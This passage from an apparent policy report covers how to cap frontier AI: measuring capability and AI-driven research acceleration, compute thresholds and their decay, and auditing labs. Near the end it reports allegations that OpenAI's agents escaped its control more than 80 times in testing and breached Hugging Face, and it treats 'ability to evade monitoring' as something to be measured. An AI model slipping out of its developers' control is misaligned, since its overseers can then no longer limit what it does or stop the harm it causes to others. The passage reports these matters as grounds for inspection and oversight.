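The best way to deal with uneven ability is to test for the danger directly. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes "threat simulation" tests in which novices attempt the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without. For the flaw-finding model, amateurs could try to break into a copy of a hospital's network. If 2% succeeded alone and 30% succeeded with the model, a judge would understand why the difference mattered. But these studies are slow, as Anthropic found with its long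 laboratory trial, and each covers only one danger.

Most of these errors make a cap too lax. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, warned that capability tests were not on track to play the role policymakers expected. Rules that take effect at a capability threshold need tests that can show when a model has reached it.

### Anthropic's answer to OpenAI

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring AI capability by pre-training loss instead of benchmarks. Pre-training teaches a model to predict text, and the loss, often expressed as "perplexity", measures how badly it predicts text it has never seen. Pachocki suggested that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI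 Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, even though they show competitors where the company stands.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, and published Anthropic's figures too, but sees three problems with using it as a limit. The main one is that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, lists some OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

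| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that forbade any loss below 0.88 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed the much more capable o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models show a smaller gap of this kind, with three successive versions of Claude Sonnet scoring 130, 133 and 140 at almost the same loss.

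The second problem Kaplan raises is that a company can change its measured loss by changing how it trains a model or formats the test. Each company also measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can tell which of two companies is improving faster but not which is ahead. The third problem is that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make models stronger.

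Kaplan therefore proposes using several measures together: a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic intends to share data with OpenAI and others. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already suggested three measures for the public: the share of AI research that AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power.

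A set of measures is harder to game than a single one, and the ability to evade monitoring is more closely tied to the danger than skill at predicting text. But a law would need to specify what happens when the measures conflict, such as whether the limit applies to a new model that is no better overall but much better at evading monitoring. If companies could decide this case by case, they would be regulating themselves again.

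The AI Futures Project favors Pachocki's idea more than Kaplan does. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think an outside body could fairly easily build a shared set of text for testing every developer's models. They expect that someone would notice blatant manipulation of the results, but warn that subtler attempts are likely and that it may be unclear what counts as manipulation. They accept that existing pre-trained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through later training alone. They also worry about "overhang", in which companies keep finding better training methods that they can't use while the limit holds, and could then catch up very quickly once somebody lifts or breaks it. They would still adopt the limit as part of a larger set of rules, because even a temporary delay gives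 people more time to work on safety.

### How METR measured acceleration at Anthropic

A cap on AI capability requires a way to measure capability. METR has tried the most obvious method, an experiment in which software developers do some tasks with AI and some without. In early 2026, METR (2026) reported that such trials were becoming unreliable because developers were declining to take part or withholding tasks they did not want to do without AI. The developers who kept taking part were probably those who gained least from AI.

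Asking employees how much AI helps them has its own problems. In its May review of Anthropic's risk report, METR found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were crude. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The monthly staff estimates that California's SB 27 would require could have the same weaknesses.

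For its November assessment, METR had far better access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

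METR compared how fast the capability scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast afterward, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier estimate was about 1.7, and that the new one is higher because METR could include unreleased models. A regulator that saw only public models would have missed part of the acceleration.

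Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When other developers' models were included, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, and guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of it, though it considers that guess very uncertain. All these figures are for well-specified tasks, which may not represent messier work.

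Outsiders can't check the 80%. Anthropic removed evidence from the report, including estimates of progress in training methods, details of what might slow research down, and forecasts. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. SB 27 would depend on a similar check. A court could examine confidential evidence in private, but a voluntary evaluator can't compel a company to produce it.

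### When a threshold falls inside the error range

The assessment mattered because Anthropic's threshold was also a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, under the July version of Anthropic's policy, meeting the threshold required the company to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause.

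In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two and a statement that the company might plausibly have passed two. METR used figures from that version to calculate 1.97 for one leading indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's threshold.

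This can happen without anyone being dishonest. With an error range as wide as METR's, results of 1.97 and 2.03 can't be told apart, yet one is below the threshold and the other above it, and a company facing a ban would argue for the lower figure.

The doubling METR measured is relative to a period that begins in March 2024. Ho and colleagues found that the best models from all developers began improving 1.95 times as fast in April 2024, so METR's baseline pace was already nearly double the earlier one. Compared with the years before 2024, progress at Anthropic might be almost four times as fast.

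Legislators would also have to say which doubling they mean. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the hidden evidence, points out that AI must speed up researchers much more than twofold to double the pace of overall progress. Some progress comes from extra training compute, which is growing no faster than before, so improvements in training methods must come perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, output is proportional to *√(labour × experiments)*, and a team with no extra computing power needs four times the labour to double its output and nine times to triple it.

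Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that the speed-up is now about tenfold, while Anthropic's staff informally report that it is about twelvefold. A law triggered when AI made "research twice as fast" could therefore have taken effect long ago or only just now, depending on whether it referred to the researchers or the results.

### Setting a limit before anyone knows the score

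Nobody knows exactly what a model can do until someone has trained it. A company could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then discover that the law forbids it. By then the danger would already exist, because thieves could steal the weights or staff could use the model. A cap therefore has to rely on forecasts, tests during training, or a safety margin below the real limit.

Forecasts work well while progress is steady. Developers can use loss to predict how strong a model will be after pre-training, and the capability index has followed a fairly straight line for long periods. But forecasts are less accurate when somebody finds a better method. Ho and colleagues show that a forecast made in September 2024 would have been slightly too low a year later, because developers had begun training models to reason through problems step by step.

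OpenAI's loss figures give a more dramatic example. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, looked at 13 models. On the scale they used, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. A regulator who extended the old trend would have seen a year's expected progress in about seven weeks. Forecasts that are too low make a cap too lax, because the regulator approves training runs that end up exceeding it.

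Tests during training catch some of these surprises. The developer can save copies of the model along the way, test them, and stop if one scores too high. During pre-training, however, the copies have not yet learned to follow instructions or use tools, so they look much weaker than the finished model will be. Testers would have to give each copy a little more training to see what it could do. Reinforcement learning is easier to monitor because the model can already attempt real tasks, and testers can watch its scores rise. OpenAI had left this stage partly unmonitored until outsiders examined its systems.

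A safety margin allows for whatever the tests and forecasts miss. Suppose legislators want no model above 170 on Epoch's scale, and officials test each developer's newest model every three months. If the pace of progress has doubled from 13 points a year to 26, a model could gain between six and seven points between tests. Its score might also be five points too low. Developers would have to stop at about 158, and models between 158 and 170 would be illegal even though legislators didn't consider them too dangerous. At the old pace, that 12-point margin amounts to nearly a year of progress.

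Regulators could narrow the margin by testing every month or paying for better tests. They could also narrow it by accepting a higher chance that some model exceeds the real limit, but they would need to say so publicly, because they would be deciding how much danger other people should live with.

### Which decisions the measures can support

Present measures are good enough for deciding which models to examine more closely. In Epoch AI's figures for December 2025, seven models had error ranges that reached above 152. Requiring further tests for all seven would have been reasonable, since an unnecessary test takes some of a developer's time and money. But no model's range lay entirely above 152, so prosecutors could not have convicted anyone if they had needed to show that a model was almost certainly over that limit.

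The same approach suits signs that AI progress is accelerating. In tests on simulated data, Ho and colleagues' method could usually detect a doubling of the rate of progress within two or three months, if the speed-up affected all models and the data were fairly clean. But when nothing had changed, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it alongside other evidence to flag possible accelerations for investigation. Such a flag could justify sending in evaluators or requiring a company to hand over internal data, but would be weak grounds for closing a research programme.

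Regulators can go further when they are assessing a particular danger. If amateurs with the flaw-finding model break into hospital networks in a threat simulation many times as often as amateurs without it, officials have good evidence for keeping the model from the public until the developer adds safeguards. They could defend that decision in court without knowing the model's overall capability. The Sanders-Casar ban on human-level systems has no comparable test, even though violators could go to prison.

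Limits on the pace of research need less measurement. To enforce a 90-day wait, an inspector mainly has to know when training ended and when the model began helping with research. Amodei's version would still need a test of whether a new model is significantly more capable than the last one, but a mistake there would make the developer wait three months rather than lose the model.

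## Using computing power as a stand-in for capability

A developer can estimate how many calculations it will take to train a model before starting, but nobody can test the model's abilities until it exists. Laws on frontier AI therefore tend to set thresholds based on calculations rather than skill. President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump later cancelled, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25, and California's SB 53 uses 10^26. Under all three, developers who exceed the threshold face more duties and more attention from officials. A cap would instead forbid training above the threshold.

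### Why lawmakers count calculations

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes a detailed case for measuring the compute used to train a model. With the same methods, a model trained with more compute predicts text better, and better prediction usually brings more skill. Researchers call these regular relationships scaling laws. Compute is also cheap to measure, and a cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm the amount without learning how the model works. A developer that uses less compute to stay below the threshold will usually get a weaker model, which partly defeats the purpose of avoiding the rule. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold doesn't affect universities and small companies.

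Compute is also harder to hide than the other ingredients of a model. Datasets and training methods are easy to copy, but a frontier training run needs thousands of chips, a building to house them and a lot of electricity. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommends using compute for this kind of regulation, but warns that doing so could centralise control over an increasingly important technology.

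Engineers estimate the compute for a language model with a simple rule:

*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

A model's parameters are mostly its weights. A token is a piece of text, on average a little shorter than an English word. To predict one token, the computer does about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the weights afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter.

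Meta trained Llama 3.1, a 2024 model with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens and then by six gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is almost four times the European threshold but 38% of the Californian one. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP.

An inspector can check the answer against the chips' running time. Meta reported about 31 million hours on chips that can each do up to 989 trillion operations a second, which makes 1.1 × 10^26 operations at full speed. That matches the answer if the chips ran at about 35% of their maximum, which is normal because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If Meta had claimed only 10^25 operations for the same hours, the chips would have been running at 9%, and the inspector would have had good reason to question the claim.

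The rule must be applied carefully to models that use only some of their parameters at a time. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the correct figure is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the European threshold. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25, well above it. Heim and Koessler found in 2024 that no standard method of counting existed. They did not think the details were critical, since training compute was growing fourfold a year and a model slightly below a threshold would soon have a successor far above it. The details would matter much more if exceeding the threshold were a crime.

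### How a fixed ceiling decays

If the law forbids training runs above 10^25 FLOP, developers can still make models more capable by choosing better data, improving the model's design and wasting fewer calculations. Ho and colleagues estimate that this algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed to reach a given capability by a factor of about six each year.

To hold capability steady, legislators would have to cut the limit just as fast. After *t* years the limit would be 10^25 / 6^*t* FLOP, which is 1.7 × 10^24 after one year and 2.8 × 10^23 after two. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, which by the formula above took about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. So within two years the law would have to forbid training runs as big as GPT-3's, although GPT-3 was far weaker than today's models.

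The sixfold figure is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six, from a 2024 study. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier paper that Ho also led, estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, which is a little under threefold a year. The choice of figure makes a large difference:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Limit needed after one year | Limit needed after two years | Today's equivalent of a 10^25 run in two years |
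|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^25 |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^25 |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 3.6 × 10^26 |

Legislators could write a falling limit into the law, but they would have to guess the rate. If the limit fell sixfold a year and the true gain was threefold, the limit would be four times too strict after two years. The opposite mistake would make it four times too lax. The true rate may now be higher than sixfold a year, since all these estimates use data from before AI was doing much of the research.

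Efficiency gains also vary with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) examines an estimate that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The improvements tested on small models explained less than a tenfold gain. Much of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, whose advantage grows as developers use more compute. A new method might therefore save nine tenths of the compute in a huge training run but very little in a small one, so no single yearly cut to a compute cap would hold large and small models at the same level of capability.

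As the limit falls, it also applies to more people. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. Together with a sixfold gain in efficiency, that would cut the price of a given capability almost eightfold a year, so a $100 million training run would cost about $13 million after one year and $1.6 million after two. Several hundred chips of a type Nvidia released in 2020 could do 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP in ten weeks. A government can track five companies with giant data centres much more easily than it can track everyone who owns a few hundred chips.

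### What Anthropic disclosed

Until December 2026, outsiders mostly had to guess how much compute the best models needed, and their public estimates were typically too high. On 4 December, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan attributes the low figures to rapid algorithmic progress.

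The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a Twitter clarification that backslashN (2026) cites in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. But "most" leaves room for exceptions, and another participant pointed out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26.

The disclosure is a problem for California because SB 53 uses the same figure to define a frontier model. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so some models that advanced the frontier in 2026 seem to fall outside the state's definition. Mowshowitz reports that AB 1, a bill introduced in December, would lower the threshold to 10^25.

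A ceiling of 10^26 operations would have done even worse, because Anthropic could have released most of its 2026 models without changing anything. Like a limit on loss, a compute ceiling could block a weaker model while allowing a stronger one. OpenAI probably used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of benchmarks, including one of PhD-level science questions.

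Compute still matters, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But a limit on the size of one training run does not restrict thousands of smaller experiments. This is a reason to limit research computing as a whole, although SB 27's exemption for models below 10^25 would again leave smaller experiments unrestricted.

### Improvements after the main training run

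Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. This was reasonable in 2024, because later training usually added about 1% to the total, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of for a language model. They accepted that improvements made after pre-training could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Since then, developers have put far more compute into reinforcement learning. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it indicated that it had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, so a law that counted only pre-training would have left out about half the total.

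California and the EU count both, which fixes that problem but doesn't solve the problem of later changes to a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning, extra training for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training. A customer could fine-tune a general model to find software flaws and barely change the count. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for the modified version only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Developers can also save compute by training a model on a stronger model's answers (distillation).

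A user can get more out of a model without further training by letting it work for longer. Producing a token takes about two operations for each parameter. Suppose the flaw-finding model has 100 billion parameters, and each attempt to break into a program takes a million tokens and has a 1% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, 100 of them have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Together they take 2 × 10^19 FLOP, or 1/500,000 of the computing power for a training run at the European threshold. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model that misses an idea once may miss it every time. But a hacker can tolerate many failures, because it is usually obvious when an attack has worked.

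Philosopher Toby Ord, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), argues that using more computing to run a model could make one below a training threshold as powerful as one above it. Ord doubts that a model like GPT-4 could make good use of 100,000 times its normal computing without much more research, but he cites tests on the ARC puzzles in which results kept improving as computing increased ten-thousandfold.

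Ord explains that the computing used to run a model would be difficult to add to the legal total, because the total would then depend on how people used the model. The developer can count its training operations once, but it can't know in advance whether a customer will ask one question or run the model on the same problem for a month. Ord suggests that a second, smaller threshold might preserve part of the approach. A cap could also limit how much computing a hosted model may use on one task, but a customer could split the task between several accounts.

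### Two limits that computers outgrew

The United States has tried before to control technology with a fixed numerical limit. During the 1990s it restricted exports of fast computers, which could help other countries design nuclear weapons. Officials measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. In 1996 the government required a licence to sell computers faster than 2,000 MTOPS to military users in countries such as China and Russia. The threshold for civilian users in those countries was 7,000 MTOPS.

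Ordinary computers soon reached the limit. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, as a machine the US government classed as a weapon. The government raised the limit repeatedly, to 85,000 MTOPS in January 2001 and 190,000 a year later. The 2002 limit was 95 times the military limit of 1996, so it had more than doubled every year on average. In December 2000 auditors working for Congress judged the system ineffective, partly because buyers could link many ordinary computers together to do the work of a fast one.

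Officials also limited the strength of encryption in exported software. From 1992 companies could easily get permission to export some programs with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion, which is few enough for an attacker to try them all. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to break one in eight days. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, broke one in three and a half hours with about 250 machines. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the government could have kept pace by raising the limit, but it moved slowly and largely abandoned the limits in 2000.

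By then the limit had left foreign customers with worse protection than Americans. Many programs kept supporting the weak encryption long after the law changed, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many websites into using it.

These cases don't prove that a compute limit on AI would fail. A frontier training run still needs thousands of specialised chips, whereas encryption is a mathematical method that anyone could publish in a book, and the export rules covered products that millions of people wanted to own. But both cases show that a fixed limit becomes outdated when the technology improves every year, and that officials tend to change it only once it has become absurd.

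AI legislators also face a harder choice than export officials did. Faster computers gave export officials one clear reason to raise the MTOPS limit. Better AI training methods are a reason to lower the computing threshold, because they make small training runs more dangerous. But cheaper computing is a reason to raise it, because more small companies then exceed it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26.

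### An adjustable first filter

The best-known critique is Sara Hooker's 2024 paper *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the research lab of the AI developer Cohere, argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

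Heim and Koessler agree with much of this. They call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, and they don't think it should generally determine which safeguards a developer must adopt. But they believe Hooker misjudges what thresholds are for, and they would use them as a first filter. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold would have to notify the government and test the model, and the test results would determine what happens next. A regulator could also require temporary safeguards for models above the threshold, if it can drop them when they prove unnecessary.

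LawAI takes a similar view in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025), which favours thresholds that officials can update and combine with other measures. Heim co-wrote it, so it isn't independent support. Another co-author, Matteo Pistillo, also co-wrote *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), which accepts that the thresholds are imprecise and looks at ways developers could get around them.

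The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Hooker criticizes fixed compute thresholds and Heim and Koessler defend adjustable ones. They still disagree about how quickly a threshold goes out of date. Heim and Koessler expected that the link between compute and risk might change gradually. The disclosure about Claude makes Hooker's worry look more serious, since a threshold misses any model that falls below it.

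Legislators have already made some of these thresholds adjustable. SB 53 requires California's technology department to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check. It can only advise the legislature, whereas the European Commission can change the EU's threshold itself. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of frontier laws, points out that the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. That power is useful because officials can act on what a model does even if nobody expected it to be dangerous.

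### Counting money instead

Lawmakers can also choose which companies to regulate based on the company itself rather than its models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues for this approach because many of the dangers come from how a company works, such as how it protects its secrets or uses its models internally, and a rule about individual models can miss them. The paper suggests that a law could apply to companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research and development.

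A spending test goes out of date more slowly than a compute threshold because the leading companies spend the savings from cheaper training on better models. It also answers an objection David Sacks made in October to Anthropic's draft federal bill. He thought the bill's 10^25 threshold would eventually cover start-ups far from the frontier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The forecast of 165 models supports him, but legislators could deal with the problem by adding a minimum level of spending.

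| Trigger | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^25 FLOP in the EU, 10^26 in California | Misses efficient models and later improvements |
| Spending | Michigan's proposed HB 4668: at least $100 million in a year and $5 million on one model | Companies can argue about which costs count |
| Revenue | SB 53's extra duties: more than $500 million in a year | Misses a well-funded company with nothing to sell yet |
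| Designation | The European Commission names a particular model | Officials have to notice the model first |

*California's AI law works by staying narrow*, an article from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, describes the Michigan bill, which does not use compute. It warns that developers will struggle to comply if every state writes its own definition.

Revenue is the weakest of these tests. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded in 2024 to build superintelligence, raised billions of dollars without selling a product. A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, tries to cover such companies by using several signs of size, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI, and more than 500 employees working on it. These criteria could also cover large companies that only use AI, so the measure adds a separate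 test of what the company's systems can do.

A company test could miss a small team that uses a clever method to build something dangerous for very little money, whatever figures the test uses. It also can't replace a capability cap, because spending shows which companies are trying to build the best models but not whether they have succeeded. A maximum training budget would lose its effect even faster than a maximum number of FLOP, because methods improve and computing also gets cheaper.

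### Compute as a trigger for scrutiny

Computing power works well for deciding which developers to examine, because mistakes have minor consequences. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some paperwork and testing. If a dangerous model falls below the threshold, officials can still step in, provided the law lets them designate models individually.

The best version would combine a spending test with a compute test. The law could cover the most capable models of any company that spends more than, say, $500 million a year on AI research, however little compute each model used. A compute threshold of 10^25 operations would cover large training runs by other companies, and a regulator would review that threshold every year. Few small start-ups would come near either threshold for now, and a company like Anthropic could not escape scrutiny by training more efficiently.

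### Compute as a ceiling

A ceiling on training compute would slow AI progress for a while, but it would not hold capability at any particular level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If efficiency also rises sixfold a year, the combined effect is equivalent to a 30-fold annual increase in compute. A fixed ceiling would stop the growth in compute but not the growth in efficiency. Scaling laws suggest that multiplying compute by a given factor brings a similar improvement each time, so progress from training would continue at about half its earlier pace, or about two fifths if efficiency rises only threefold a year.

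The real effect could be larger, because researchers who can't do big training runs may never discover methods that work only at scale. It could also be smaller, because companies would have spare chips and could use them for experiments on efficiency or to let existing models work longer on each problem. A limit on all research computing would block those experiments.

Halving the pace of AI progress could still greatly help people who need time to work on safety, and a ceiling on computing power is much easier to check than a capability score. The ceiling makes most sense as a short-term limit on the very largest training runs, expiring after a year or so.

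## Checking and punishing violations within one country

If Congress limited the share of computing power that a developer may use for research on better models and banned models above a certain level of capability, the law would cover about five well-known American companies. The government would still need inspectors with access to those companies' internal operations, and penalties that could deter firms with tens of billions of dollars in revenue.

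### Finding the companies a cap covers

The simplest method is to require a company to register when its research spending or its largest training run passes a threshold. Officials could check the registration against records that the company doesn't control, such as chip suppliers' sales records and cloud companies' bills, which show who rented how many chips and for how long.

Cloud records matter most for developers that don't own data centres. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities and report certain large training runs by those customers. A domestic cap would need similar reports on American customers. The regulator would also have to combine the reports, because a developer that rented a third of its chips from each of three cloud companies might look small to each of them.

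Electricity use can reveal the largest sites. An AI chip that does a thousand trillion calculations per second needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. A million of them need 1.4 gigawatts, more than a large nuclear reactor usually produces, and the power company would notice a site that size. But 10,000 chips, which could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about a month at ordinary efficiency, need only 14 megawatts. Many data centres unrelated to AI use more than that. Power records would therefore help officials find a giant developer, but for a smaller one they would need the cloud bills.

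### Checking how a company uses its chips

Large computing clusters run software that assigns chips to jobs, and it can log who started each job, how many chips it used and for how long. An auditor can check that the logs account for all the chips the company owns, and compare the logs with the electricity bill. The logs could also confirm that a company has kept a promise to stop. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which House Democrats said that OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models by late October. Inspectors with the logs could verify such a pause fairly quickly, while the public has to trust the company.

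Auditors can't examine every job, so they would take samples. Suppose a company runs 100,000 jobs a month and gives 1% of them a false label. A random sample of 300 jobs has a 95% chance of including at least one of these. But a company that wanted to hide research would probably mislabel a few enormous jobs. If it mislabelled only ten, and those ten used a fifth of its computing power, a random sample of 300 jobs would have a 3% chance of including one. Auditors would do much better to pick chips and times at random and examine whichever job was running. With 20 picks, they would have a 99% chance of hitting at least one of the ten.

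Auditors would also have to recognise false labels. Suppose a job trains the flaw-finding model to notice mistakes in its own code. A manager could honestly call this safety research, because the model's code will have fewer security holes, but it is also capability research, because the model becomes a better programmer. Lifland and colleagues would spare auditors this judgement by making companies publish their safety work, with limited exceptions. But research on finding software flaws would often need an exception, because publishing it could help criminals, and auditors would then still have to judge the label.

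Regulators could instead list the activities that count. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, proposes specifying which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. If a company passed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move resources from those activities to serving customers or making AI safer. An auditor can more easily check whether a computing job trained a new model than why somebody ran it. Regulators would need to revise the list often as research methods changed.

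How a developer labels its uses of computing power matters. Suppose a developer has 100 units and the law limits research on better models to 30% of them. It actually uses 45 units for that research, 10 for safety and 45 for customers.

| What the developer does | Research reported | Total reported | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 45 | 100 | 45% |
| Calls 10 units of research "safety" | 35 | 100 | 35% |
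| Also calls 5 units of research "customer service" | 30 | 100 | 30% |
| Reports honestly, but pays a start-up to do 15 units of the research and gives the freed chips to customers | 30 | 100 | 30% |
| Reports honestly, but moves 22 units of research to a start-up, along with the chips | 23 | 78 | 29% |
| Reports honestly and buys 50 more units of chips for customers | 45 | 150 | 30% |

The developer benefits from 45 units of research in every row. Chips that run a finished model do much the same work whoever uses the answers, so a false "customer service" label might not be obvious. Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* distinguishes between running a model for outside customers and running it within the lab as part of a training programme. A lab could run a model overnight to write practice problems for its successor, and the log would show only that the model was running.

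Auditors could catch that by checking the next model's training data, which developers generally keep track of. If the model learned from those practice problems, the job was research. For outsourced work, the law could count all research that a developer pays for or has a right to use. The start-up's 15 units would then bring the developer's share to 45 out of 115, or 39%, and moving 22 units along with the chips would leave the share at 45%. This rule wouldn't cover an independent start-up that the developer bought a year later, and it wouldn't change the last row, which is legal under a percentage limit.

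### Testing models before anyone can buy them

An audit of computing power shows how much effort a company puts into improving its models, but not how capable they have become, so a ban on capability also needs tests. Testing can't wait until release, because a developer can use a model to write code and design experiments without ever releasing it. The natural times to test are during training, before staff first use the model for research, and after any large change to the model or its tools.

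Inspectors also need to know that the model they tested is the one the staff are using. They could record a fingerprint of the weights, which is a short code calculated from the file. Altering the file changes the code, so if the fingerprint is different a month later, the developer would have to explain what it changed. This would also help to enforce a deployment lag, because the record would show when the weights last changed.

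California's lawsuit against OpenAI illustrates what can go wrong before a model is released. AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued in November over what he considers deceptive safety claims and models that could endanger the public. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI leaves out or removes safeguards while it trains and experiments with its models. OpenAI's position, as he describes it, is that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face reported the attack days later. He also says the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These are one side's allegations, but a regulator that examined only finished products would have had little chance of preventing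 such incidents.

OpenAI has since improved its monitoring. Constantin reports that when the company ran its new monitors on a replay of the Hugging Face breach, they flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. That is encouraging, but an attack is easier to catch when the designers have already studied it. A government inspector could set a harder test using records of incidents at other companies.

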